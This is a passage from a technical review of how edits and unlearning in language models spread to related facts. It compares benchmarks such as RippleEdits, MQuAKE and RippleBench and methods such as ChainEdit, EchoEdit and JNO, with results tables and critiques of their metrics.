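|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

GPT-3 was good at combining the new fact with others but poor at logical generalization, where LLaMA did better despite being 25 times smaller. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions for each model, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% and LLaMA 28%. Declining is sometimes sensible. For example, one edit makes Bill Gates the husband of Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries ago, and a well-informed model might reasonably respond that the consequences are unknown.

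Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and editor. Depending on the combination, the model gave the old answer in 10% to 32% of failures and gave a wrong answer or withheld one in the rest. For example, with ROME on LLaMA, the model kept the old answer in 20.5% of failures, withheld an answer in 45% and gave a wrong one in 34.5%. Since the filter had confirmed that the model could recall these facts, the edits had usually disturbed related facts without updating them correctly.

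The 68% is somewhat too high for entailed changes, because the sample also includes failures on preservation and relation specificity questions. The old answer is correct on those questions, so a failure can't count as "no effect".

### What multi-hop questions added

*MQuAKE* covers longer chains of reasoning than RippleEdits, with questions that take two to four steps. The questions come from chains of Wikidata facts in which GPT-J could reproduce every fact. For each chain, ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question that leads from one end to the other. One question is about the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, Pixar and Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

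Most experiments use 3,000 of these 9,218 counterfactual cases. In 2024 the dataset's creators fixed conflicts between edits in this subset. Another 1,868 cases use real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new prime minister.

The main addition is a check on the whole chain after the edit. Testers ask the edited model for each fact in the new chain separately, then ask the combined question in three versions. A case passes if the model answers any of the three correctly. The table below gives GPT-J's results on the counterfactual cases, in percent. For the last column, testers prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

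| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact recalled | Combined question | Combined question, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, the model knew every fact in the new chain in 91.3% of cases but answered only 7.0% of the questions that combined those facts. Missing facts can't explain a gap that large. A realistic ceiling is 40.5%, the share of the original questions that the unedited model answered although it knew all the facts. Compared with that ceiling, MEMIT removed about four fifths of the model's already weak ability to combine facts.

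Written reasoning helped ROME most, almost entirely on short chains. With it, the ROME-edited model answered 37.3% of two-step questions correctly, nearly matching the unedited model's 39.5%, so the model can often use an edited fact once it has written it down. It scored 10.0% on three-step questions, against 31.1% for the unedited model, and 7.7% on four-step questions, against 52.4%. Length may not be the only cause, because longer chains also tend to contain more edits, and ROME did worse on chains with three or four edits.

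Testing real changes didn't make the task easier for ROME and MEMIT. Both installed all of the new facts, but the edited models correctly answered only 0.3% of the combined questions without written reasoning. MEND did much better with written reasoning, scoring 38.2% compared with 46.8% for the unedited model, but its score fell to 4.6% when the testers installed all 1,868 changes together.

A model can also reach the correct final answer through a wrong intermediate answer. One question in *MQuAKE* leads from Xbox Live to Microsoft, its chief executive Satya Nadella, his birthplace Hyderabad, and finally Asia. A model that named the wrong chief executive could still guess "Asia". *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right. This metric works only for systems that state their intermediate answers.

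*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) instead scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full two-step question separately. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister and the model can't name the prime minister's wife, the separate scores show whether it fails to name Sunak as prime minister, can no longer name Sunak's wife, or answers both correctly but fails to combine them. Losing the fact about Sunak's wife would be spillover from the edit, but a score for the full question alone would count it as a reasoning failure.

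### Writing the consequences into the model

If an edited model doesn't infer the consequences of an edit, the editing method can derive them first and install them as further edits. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives them using rules from Wikidata, which it finds by looking for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation. This search produced 3,120 candidate rules, of which about 180 were kept after screening by a language model. Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of their father. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit prompts the model for the name of Carol's spouse. If the output is "Mary", ChainEdit installs the fact that Carol is Alice's father together with the fact that Mary is her mother.

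The results below are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RippleEdits' popular edits. MEMIT-Merge is a variant of MEMIT for making several edits to the same subject. Dong and colleagues combine the two composition criteria into one score and call preservation "forgetfulness", although a higher score still means more facts survive.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reliability | Logical generalization | Composition | Aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
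|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 75.7 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.0 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 73.2 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 72.5 | 39.6 | 33.0 |

Logical generalization roughly tripled, but MEMIT's reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because it handles several edits to the same subject badly. MEMIT-Merge avoided most of this loss.

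The gain is real, but calling it "generalization" overstates it, because the rules target relations in RippleEdits and ChainEdit therefore often installs the very fact that a test question is about. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on composition questions, which are much harder to anticipate because the new object may have any number of facts attached to it. The approach also treats some likely consequences as certain. Dong and colleagues keep rules that the judging model rates "usually true" as well as those it rates "true", and one of their sample rules derives a person's nationality from their birthplace. When a rule allows two outcomes, such as which of two new siblings takes the other's father, their templates can represent both, but the user has to choose between them.

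Dong and colleagues also criticize RippleEdits for relying on facts from Wikidata that the model may not know. If an edit says that someone studied at a certain university, the model needs to know where the university is to answer a question about the city they studied in. Cohen and colleagues' filter addresses much the same problem. Dong and colleagues instead made several adapted versions of the benchmark, including one that removes questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know and one that states the missing fact in the prompt.

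Even without ChainEdit, stating the fact raised MEMIT-Merge's composition score from 33.2% to 68.4%, but its logical generalization score rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%. Removing the questions about unfamiliar facts left logical generalization almost unchanged, at 19.5%. Much of the failure at composition therefore seems to come from intermediate facts that the model hasn't learned or doesn't retrieve when needed. Logical generalization fails mostly because the model doesn't apply the rule.

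### Looking up the consequences when a question comes

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and supplies the edits when it answers a question. *MQuAKE* introduced a simple version called MeLLo, which stores the edits as sentences in a searchable list. The model breaks a question into steps and gives a provisional answer to each. MeLLo then retrieves the stored edit closest to that step, and if the model finds that the edit contradicts its provisional answer, it uses the edit instead.

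On GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the counterfactual questions, about double ROME's best score. With GPT-3.5 it correctly answered 52.1%, but this fell to 30.9% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 cases. Part of the drop came from retrieval, as the share of cases in which MeLLo found every edit it needed fell from 88.1% to 59.7%.

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the facts surrounding an edit. It extracts a small graph of facts near the edit from Wikidata and adds related entities that the model recalls. A language model then writes rules for updating or removing the facts in the graph that the edit affects. A planner trained on GPT-4o's output splits each question into steps. EchoEdit answers each step twice, once from the graph and once from the text of the edit, and a separate checker chooses between the answers if they disagree.

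On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on *MQuAKE*'s counterfactual questions and 89.4% on its questions about real changes. MEMIT scored 7.1% and 45.3%, and DecKER, the strongest competitor, scored 58.2% and 81.7%. Like EchoEdit, DecKER leaves the model's weights unchanged. On RippleEdits, EchoEdit scored 53.1% for popular edits and 53.7% for random ones, while MEMIT scored 8.0% and 9.4%.

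Most of EchoEdit's advantage comes from the graph. Without it, the counterfactual score fell from 68.6% to 32.8%, while removing the planner lowered it only to 56.5%. The result is hard to interpret as a test of editing because EchoEdit looks facts up, although that is a good way to run a question-answering system. RippleEdits and MQuAKE both took their answers from Wikidata, so EchoEdit can consult the source of the correct answers. Its score measures how well the whole system answers, and the model's own stored facts haven't changed.

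The RippleEdits figures aren't comparable with those in other papers either. Shi and colleagues report a weighted average over the criteria. On popular edits, MEMIT's average of 8.0% is lower than its lowest score on any single criterion in Dong and colleagues' experiments, so averaging alone can't explain the difference. EchoEdit's lead over other methods in the same experiment is better evidence than its 53% score.

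### Whether propagation and leakage go together

ChainEdit is meant to spread an edit to more related facts, while methods such as AlphaEdit are meant to keep other facts unchanged. Huang and colleagues argue that these goals can't be planned separately, because both effects come from the same change to the weights. On average across five editors applied to GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same changed from right to wrong.

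Their argument starts from the picture of a layer as a lookup table that turns keys into values. Suppose an edit moves Messi to Inter Miami. His team and his league should both change, and the keys for these two facts are probably similar because both are about Messi. If $W'$ is the edited matrix, $k_i$ and $k_j$ are two keys, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the values they should produce, then

$$\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert\le\lVert W'\rVert\,\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert$$

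where $\lVert W'\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Two nearly identical keys can produce very different values only if the matrix stretches vectors a great deal, so the new values for related facts have to be compatible with each other.

Leakage follows from a similar argument. Messi's nationality should stay the same, but its key may also be close to the key for his team. Let $d$ be the cosine similarity between the two keys, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If the value for his nationality must not move at all and the update has a limited size, then the largest possible change to the value for his team is proportional to

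$$\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.9, the editor can make only 44% of the change it could make with unrelated keys, and at 0.99 it can make 14%.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this coupling in the results of the five editors. Preserved facts were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited key, and when the preserved keys were clustered more tightly together. Facts that should change were updated correctly more often when their keys were moderately close to the edited key than when they were very close or very far. Greater similarity between the facts' gradients, an indicator that Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, also went with more correct updates. Huang and colleagues note that these findings are correlations.

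Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), chooses the new values for the edited fact and its dependent facts together, by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log p(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}\frac{\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2}{\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert^2}$$

The first term makes each value lead to the right new answer $o_i^*$. The second penalizes large changes from the layer's current output $Wk_i$, and the penalty grows with $d_i$, the key's highest similarity to any key that the editor should protect. The third keeps the values of closely related facts from moving too far apart. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The formula here omits a tiny constant in the last denominator that prevents division by zero. Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the chosen values would produce the intended answers, and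 it rejects the edit if too many would not.

The experiments support a weaker link between updating some facts and preserving others than a strict trade-off. Of the five editors on GPT-J, GLAME updated the most facts correctly (68.2%) and damaged the fewest (54.5%). Removing JNO's extra protection for preserved facts lowered relation specificity on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 72.4% to 56.1%, while logical generalization fell from 72.1% to 70.8%. If protecting some facts held back updates to others, removing the protection should have increased logical generalization.

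### How far current methods get

Huang and colleagues compared JNO with nine other methods on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits, applied in successive batches of ten. Some of the results for Llama 3 are below, in percent. SAKE steers the model's activations.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Reliability | Logical generalization | Composition | Aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
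| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO is clearly ahead on everything except reliability, which is lower because it refused 3.7% of the edits. Refusing them still helped overall, since logical generalization dropped from 72.1% to 66.4% without the check that refuses edits. The refused edits are too few to account for the whole 5.7-point difference, so at least part of it probably comes from avoiding damage to the other edits, which share the same weights. Even without the check, JNO beat the other methods on logical generalization, composition, relation specificity and preservation.

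Huang and colleagues gave every method the dependent facts to install along with the edit. This explains why MEMIT scores 58.3% on logical generalization in their experiments but only 18.6% in Dong and colleagues' experiments. When ChainEdit supplied the dependent facts in the latter, MEMIT scored 58.7%. JNO's 72.1% therefore mostly measures how well it installs consequences that something else has already worked out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that testing on dependent facts the editor never received would be a stronger test of generalization.

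When a weight editor is given only the edit, models of this size still score around 20% on logical generalization. When the editor is also given the consequences, the best method misses more than a quarter of them and about two fifths of the composition questions. It also fails more than a quarter of the relation specificity questions. Without the unedited model's score on the same questions, it is unclear how many of those the model answered correctly before the edit.

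Systems that look facts up do better on multi-step questions, and EchoEdit's 89.4% on real changes is good enough to be useful. But the main experiments with ChainEdit, EchoEdit and JNO all use models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well a current frontier model would work out the consequences of a new fact in its prompt. GPT-3 already averaged 78% to 90% on RippleEdits in 2023 when given the new fact in its prompt.

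## Mapping how far a change spreads and predicting where

RippleEdits and CounterFact test only facts close to the edit, so they can't show how quickly the damage fades with distance, for example from Paris landmarks to French history to organic chemistry. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to generate questions at many distances from the target of a change, so testers can plot damage against distance.

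### Ripple curves

The starting point is the loss on a single concept $c$, such as flu vaccines:

$$\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)$$

Here $U(\theta,c)$ is the original model's accuracy on questions about $c$, and $U(\theta',c)$ is the changed model's accuracy on the same questions. Let $c_0$ be the target of the change and $d(c_0,c)$ the distance from the target to another concept. The ripple curve at distance $x$ is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

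$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c\,:\,d(c_0,c)=x}\bigl[\Delta(c)\bigr]$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 40% on the ten concepts closest to the target, and from 70% to 66% on concepts ranked around 500th in closeness. The curve of accuracy loss then drops from 30 points to 4. In this curve, as in drawdown, newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones.

The target in the experiments is hazardous biology, as covered by WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. RippleBench turns these into a much larger test in four stages:

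1. A language model assigns a topic to each of the 1,273 WMDP questions. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin, for instance, gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. This yields 584 seed topics.
2. For each seed topic, a search program ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to it. An article's rank is its distance from the seed.
3. A language model extracts facts from each article, and another uses them to write five multiple-choice questions.
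4. The tester puts the questions to the model before and after the change and computes the loss at each distance.

The result is 352,961 different questions. Each appears between seven and eight times on average, and most appear at several distances, because one article can be a neighbor of several seeds. An article might be the 700th-nearest neighbor of anthrax and the fifth-nearest of smallpox, so some damage that looks distant from one target may be close to another.

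Rank is also a rough measure of distance. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th may still be closely related to it, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be off topic. Words with two meanings also distort the ranking. The article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking by asking crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, but only at chance level when both were distant. The curve is therefore meaningful over broad ranges of ranks, but a difference between ranks 600 and 700 means little.

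### Eight unlearning methods compared

Rinberg and colleagues used the questions to test eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most on topics near the target and less on more distant ones. TAR and GradDiff suppressed the target most, and they also lowered accuracy most on distant topics. GradDiff trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text, while TAR also trains it to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. RR and PB&J kept accuracy on distant topics close to the original model's.

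The paper's summary that all eight methods cause non-trivial losses far from the target seems too strong for those last two. The differences between methods are still useful. A developer who tested only the target and a general benchmark would learn little about the biology in between, where a medical user would notice the loss.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on other models to find out whether the curves depend on the method or the model. They tested ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. They tested RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text, on Zephyr-7B. Each method's curve had nearly the same shape and height on every model. They conclude that a ripple curve depends mainly on the method. The evidence is good for ELM, which they tested on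 four model families including Llama, but thinner for RMU, which they tested on two. They ran the other six methods only on Llama.

The curves also depend on when training stops. With ELM, accuracy dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, while with RMU it fell steadily. A developer who picks the version that has forgotten the most could therefore end up with more damage elsewhere than in a slightly earlier or later version.

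The uneven spread of correct answers could affect all of these curves. The right answer is B or C in 82% of the questions and A in only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the losses, since both versions of the model get the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference among the letters. A broken model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would score 44% if it always chose C, but 10% if it always chose A.

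### The gap next to the target

The unlearned models did badly on the WMDP questions but much better on questions about the nearest neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts, and they warn that an attacker could use the same test to find neighboring topics that get around the unlearning. If so, unlearning damages harmless knowledge far from the target while leaving much of the risky knowledge close to it.

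The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The RippleBench questions, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, may be easier than WMDP's. Rinberg and colleagues reply that crowd workers found the generated questions about equally hard at every distance, but that doesn't show how hard they are relative to WMDP's. A fairer test would first subtract the original model's score on each set. The gap also shrinks considerably when they plot accuracy against the similarity of the articles instead of their rank, because the first few ranks can cover very small differences in similarity.

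### Whether edits spread like unlearning

RippleBench is meant for any targeted change, but these experiments cover only unlearning. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning directly with editing, treating the two as one optimization problem with different goals. An edit pushes the model toward a new answer, such as 1955 for the year the DNA double helix was discovered, while unlearning pushes it toward a state that favors no answer. In practice, they also trained the unlearned models to keep the rewritten fact, so their unlearning replaces knowledge as well as suppressing it.

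They applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. The questions cover biology, economics, history and physics at three levels. Root questions are broad ("What is the DNA double helix?"), intermediate questions concern a concept's role in a field, and leaf questions concern specific details or applications.

The clearest results come from open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Editing changed related facts in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for unlearning. For example, an edit to the year the double helix was discovered might also change the year the model gives for a discovery about RNA. The old fact remained in 35% of cases after unlearning and 20% after editing. Edited models contradicted themselves in 30% of cases, and unlearned models in 12%. Luo and colleagues conclude that editing spreads too far and unlearning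 doesn't spread far enough. Their conclusion about unlearning is consistent with the gap that RippleBench found beside its targets.

Their multiple-choice results are much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues define over-spreading as the average change in predictions on related questions, and under-spreading as the share of those predictions that stay the same. But they estimate both from accuracy on multi-hop questions. For an edited model, the over-spreading score is

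$$1-\text{Acc}_{\text{multi-hop}}$$

and for an unlearned model, the under-spreading score is $\text{Acc}_{\text{multi-hop}}$ itself. If both models answered 25% of these questions correctly, the edited one would score 75% for over-spreading and the unlearned one 25% for under-spreading, although the two had behaved identically. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question can also mean that an edit failed to reach a fact it should have changed, which is the opposite of over-spreading.

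Many of the accuracies are also close to 25%, the level of chance with four options. They move in steps of 4.17 points, which suggests that each test had 24 questions and that each step is a single answer. Luo and colleagues are also inconsistent about which edits spread furthest, naming those at higher levels of the hierarchy in their introduction and those at lower levels in their results section.

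In one striking case in their tables, they edited Llama-3-8B on a physics fact and then tested it on unrelated MMLU subjects. Accuracy stayed at 63% when the edit used 100 examples at the root level, but fell to about 25%, which is chance level, with 100 examples at the intermediate or leaf level. Here, editing details did more damage than editing a broad concept, the opposite of what people would expect from the hierarchy.

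### Gradient similarity as a forecast

A ripple curve describes damage after it has happened. Qin and colleagues looked for a quantity that a tester can compute before the edit and that predicts which related facts will change. Their hypothesis is that facts which rely on the same weights will move together when an editor changes those weights. The gradient of an answer's probability lists how strongly each weight affects that answer, so they compare the gradients of the two facts:

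$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\bigr)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and original answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact. A value near 1 means the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

A made-up model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose that an editor makes "Paris" a less likely location for the Louvre by moving the weights a small step against that answer's gradient, $(3,4)$. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by $(-0.03,-0.04)$. To a first approximation, the probability of any other answer changes by the product of its own gradient with this step:

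| Original fact | Gradient | GradSim with the edited fact | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in Paris | (3, 4) | 1 | −0.25 |
| The Louvre is in France | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

For the second row, the cosine is $(3\cdot4+4\cdot3)/(5\cdot5)=0.96$, and the change is $4\cdot(-0.03)+3\cdot(-0.04)=-0.24$. The model becomes less likely to place the Louvre in France almost as fast as it becomes less likely to place it in Paris, while its answer about Japan does not change.

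GradSim is a cosine, so it ignores the length of the gradient. In the example, a fact with the gradient $(0.4,0.3)$ would have the same GradSim of 0.96, but its probability would fall by only 0.024. GradSim measures whether two facts are tied together, but that tie does not ensure that the second fact changes correctly. "France" becomes less likely, but nothing in the calculation makes "Italy" more likely.

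### How well the forecast works

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits questions, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. They measured success by the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the right answer, by the rise in the right answer's log-probability, and by that rise divided by the rise for the edited fact itself, which adjusts for some edits being harder than others. GradSim correlated positively with success, and the highest correlation was 0.85.

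That figure probably overstates how well GradSim would rank the facts around a successful edit. The data fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to edits that worked and edits that didn't. If the clusters differ in average GradSim, that difference can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each cluster. Removing failed edits first, as Cohen and colleagues do for RippleEdits, would show whether the figure is inflated.

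A more serious problem is that GradSim has very little support as a predictor of spillover, though it has some as a predictor of entailed changes. On the two RippleEdits criteria where the answer should stay the same, preservation and relation specificity, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim matters only where knowledge should change. But the hypothesis was that facts stored in the same weights change together, and an editing method doesn't distinguish the facts that should change from those that shouldn't. Preserved facts with a high GradSim should therefore have been damaged more than others, and apparently they weren't.

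The evidence that gradients show where a model stores a fact is also limited. Qin and colleagues worded one fact three ways and found that the gradient's size varied across the layers of a Llama model in much the same way each time. But two gradients can have the same total size in every layer and still involve different weights.

They then examined three kinds of failure, which the paper's abstract links to very low GradSim. The details are more varied than that.

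The first is negation. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities for the plain and negated sentences rose almost together, and GradSim between them was very high. This fits the hypothesis well, since the two sentences share most of their words and probably most of the relevant weights, but the high GradSim contradicts the abstract.

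Qin and colleagues use "over-rippling" for cases where an edited model gives the new answer to other questions too. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The researchers compared the edited fact's gradient with the gradients of both answers to the language question. The similarity was much higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic", so the edit also made "Syria" a more likely answer to that question.

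Questions in another language were the only case where GradSim was simply low. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other. Few of the edits carried over, and most GradSim values were close to zero. The model seems to have stored the English and Chinese versions of a fact largely separately, whereas a person who learns in English that DiCaprio is Syrian also knows it in Chinese.

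These cases are consistent with a change spreading through shared weights, whether or not the facts are logically connected, but they don't prove it. Qin and colleagues say they found only a correlation, and they did not alter the similarity of two facts to see whether the spread changed.

### Two maps of the same facts

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* by studying facts that an edit should leave unchanged. They arranged about 30,000 facts in two graphs. The first is an ordinary knowledge graph, in which facts are close if they connect the same people, places or things. The second links facts with similar embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent them. Their method, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), checks for damage among the facts closest to the edited one in the second graph.

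They measured damage as a rise in perplexity, which is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

for a sentence of $t$ tokens, where $p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean that it found the sentence less likely. The table shows how perplexity changed on true sentences after one edit to GPT-2 XL, the only model in the study:

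| Editor | Knowledge graph: direct neighbors | Knowledge graph: unconnected facts | Similarity map: direct neighbors | Similarity map: unconnected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.77 | 10.54 | 10.99 | 8.94 |
| MEND | 0.86 | 1.66 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ROME | −2.20 | 4.69 | 1.05 | −0.96 |
| MEMIT | 0.62 | −4.10 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With the first three editors, facts unconnected to the edit in the knowledge graph suffered more than its direct neighbors, the opposite of what would be expected if the graph predicted damage. On the similarity map, direct neighbors suffered more, as expected. MEMIT's damage instead followed the knowledge graph, and the similarity map barely distinguished near facts from distant ones. After 200 MEMIT edits, however, the similarity map showed the same pattern as with the other editors, with a rise of 1.18 for neighbors and a fall of 0.80 for unconnected facts.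 The differences are mostly small and come from one old model, so they support the idea that the similarity map predicts damage but don't establish it.

Wang and colleagues also mapped the damage. They edited 100 facts in turn with MEMIT and linked each edited subject to the subjects its edit had disturbed most. As this map grew, its links came to resemble the similarity map more and the knowledge graph less, though its match with the similarity map was far from complete. In the number of links per subject, the similarity map was still closer to the knowledge graph than to the damage map.

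If damage is concentrated in a few facts, an editor can repair it with little work. Wang and colleagues propose finding the facts that an edit affected most and teaching them to the model again. Repairing five facts per edit lowered overall perplexity, while repairing ten was slightly worse, probably because each repair is itself another edit. They justify the approach by observing that few facts change significantly, but their threshold almost guarantees this result, even after a very damaging edit. They count a change as significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the average, and they say that the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, in which only about 2% of values are that high.

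### What similarity can and cannot predict

GradSim compares facts through the model's weights, and GIE compares them through its activations. GradSim was informative only about facts that should change, while GIE had some success with facts that should not. Huang and colleagues likewise found more damage to preserved facts whose keys lay close to the edited key. Similar representations therefore have better support than similar gradients as predictors of spillover.

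Neither measure shows whether a change is right. An edit to DiCaprio's citizenship should change the answer to the language question but should not make the model put "Syria" after a negation, and internal similarity gets both cases wrong. A tester therefore needs the model's similarities to find the questions at risk, and needs logic and world knowledge to decide what the answers should be.

RippleBench measures distance with a separate program that compares Wikipedia articles, so its distances reflect how similar the texts are rather than how the tested model organizes its knowledge. Text similarity seems to be a workable substitute, given how closely ELM's curves agreed across four model families. A better test would draw the same curves twice, once using article similarity and once using similarity inside the model, to see which declines more smoothly.

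### Probing with inputs that no one wrote

Every test so far needs a list of facts, and it can't detect damage to a fact that isn't on the list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, use artificial inputs instead. Before a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into an embedding. They take the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt, written as a matrix $E$, and add random noise:

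$$\tilde E=E+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise can cover the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The result lies near the original prompt but corresponds to no actual sentence. Since such an input has no correct answer, they compare the model's internal state at the last token before and after editing:

$$\text{Embedding stability}=\cos\bigl(h_{\text{before}},h_{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

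They made 6,000 of these inputs from 2,000 prompts. A companion measure, text stability, makes the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts that relate to a fact but have no single right answer. Neither measure needs labels, so both are easy to extend. Their own method, EVK-Edit, adds a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs. The results for Llama 3 after 1,000 edits were as follows, with cosines multiplied by 100.

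| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | CounterFact neighborhood prompts | zsRE unrelated questions | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 32.9 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 32.8 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 33.3 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

As in earlier experiments, there was no measurable damage on zsRE's unrelated questions, but the stability scores show that the model's internal states had shifted a good deal. The stability scores also differ little between editors. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are 7 points apart on neighborhood prompts but less than half a point apart on embedding stability, where MEMIT does better.

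Liu and colleagues argue that conventional benchmarks overestimate these editors, because the same methods score above 90 for successful edits and below 90 for stability. These scores aren't comparable, because the first is a percentage of correct answers and the second is a cosine similarity. No one knows whether a cosine similarity of 0.83 is low enough to mean a changed answer. The internal state could shift without affecting the output, or a small shift could replace "Paris" with "Rome".

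Like other before-and-after measures, embedding stability also counts required changes as damage. Adding a little noise to "The Louvre stands in the city of" leaves what is effectively the same edited question, so an edit that carries over well to paraphrases may score lower. Results for EVK-Edit are consistent with this. When Liu and colleagues increased the weight of its penalty tenfold on Llama 3, the score on neighborhood prompts rose from 78.3% to 80.5%, but success fell from 90.4% to 89.4% on paraphrases and from 99.3% to 98.1% on the edited prompts.

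EVK-Edit's lead in stability is unsurprising, because its training penalty uses the same kind of noise as the test. Its improvement over AlphaEdit on neighborhood prompts, from 77.2% to 80.0%, is better evidence, because the penalty did not use those prompts. Noise around an edited prompt therefore seems to carry some information about neighboring facts. The noise test is most useful for flagging changes that a fixed set of questions missed, but a tester would still have to write ordinary questions to find out what had changed.

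### Damage over many edits

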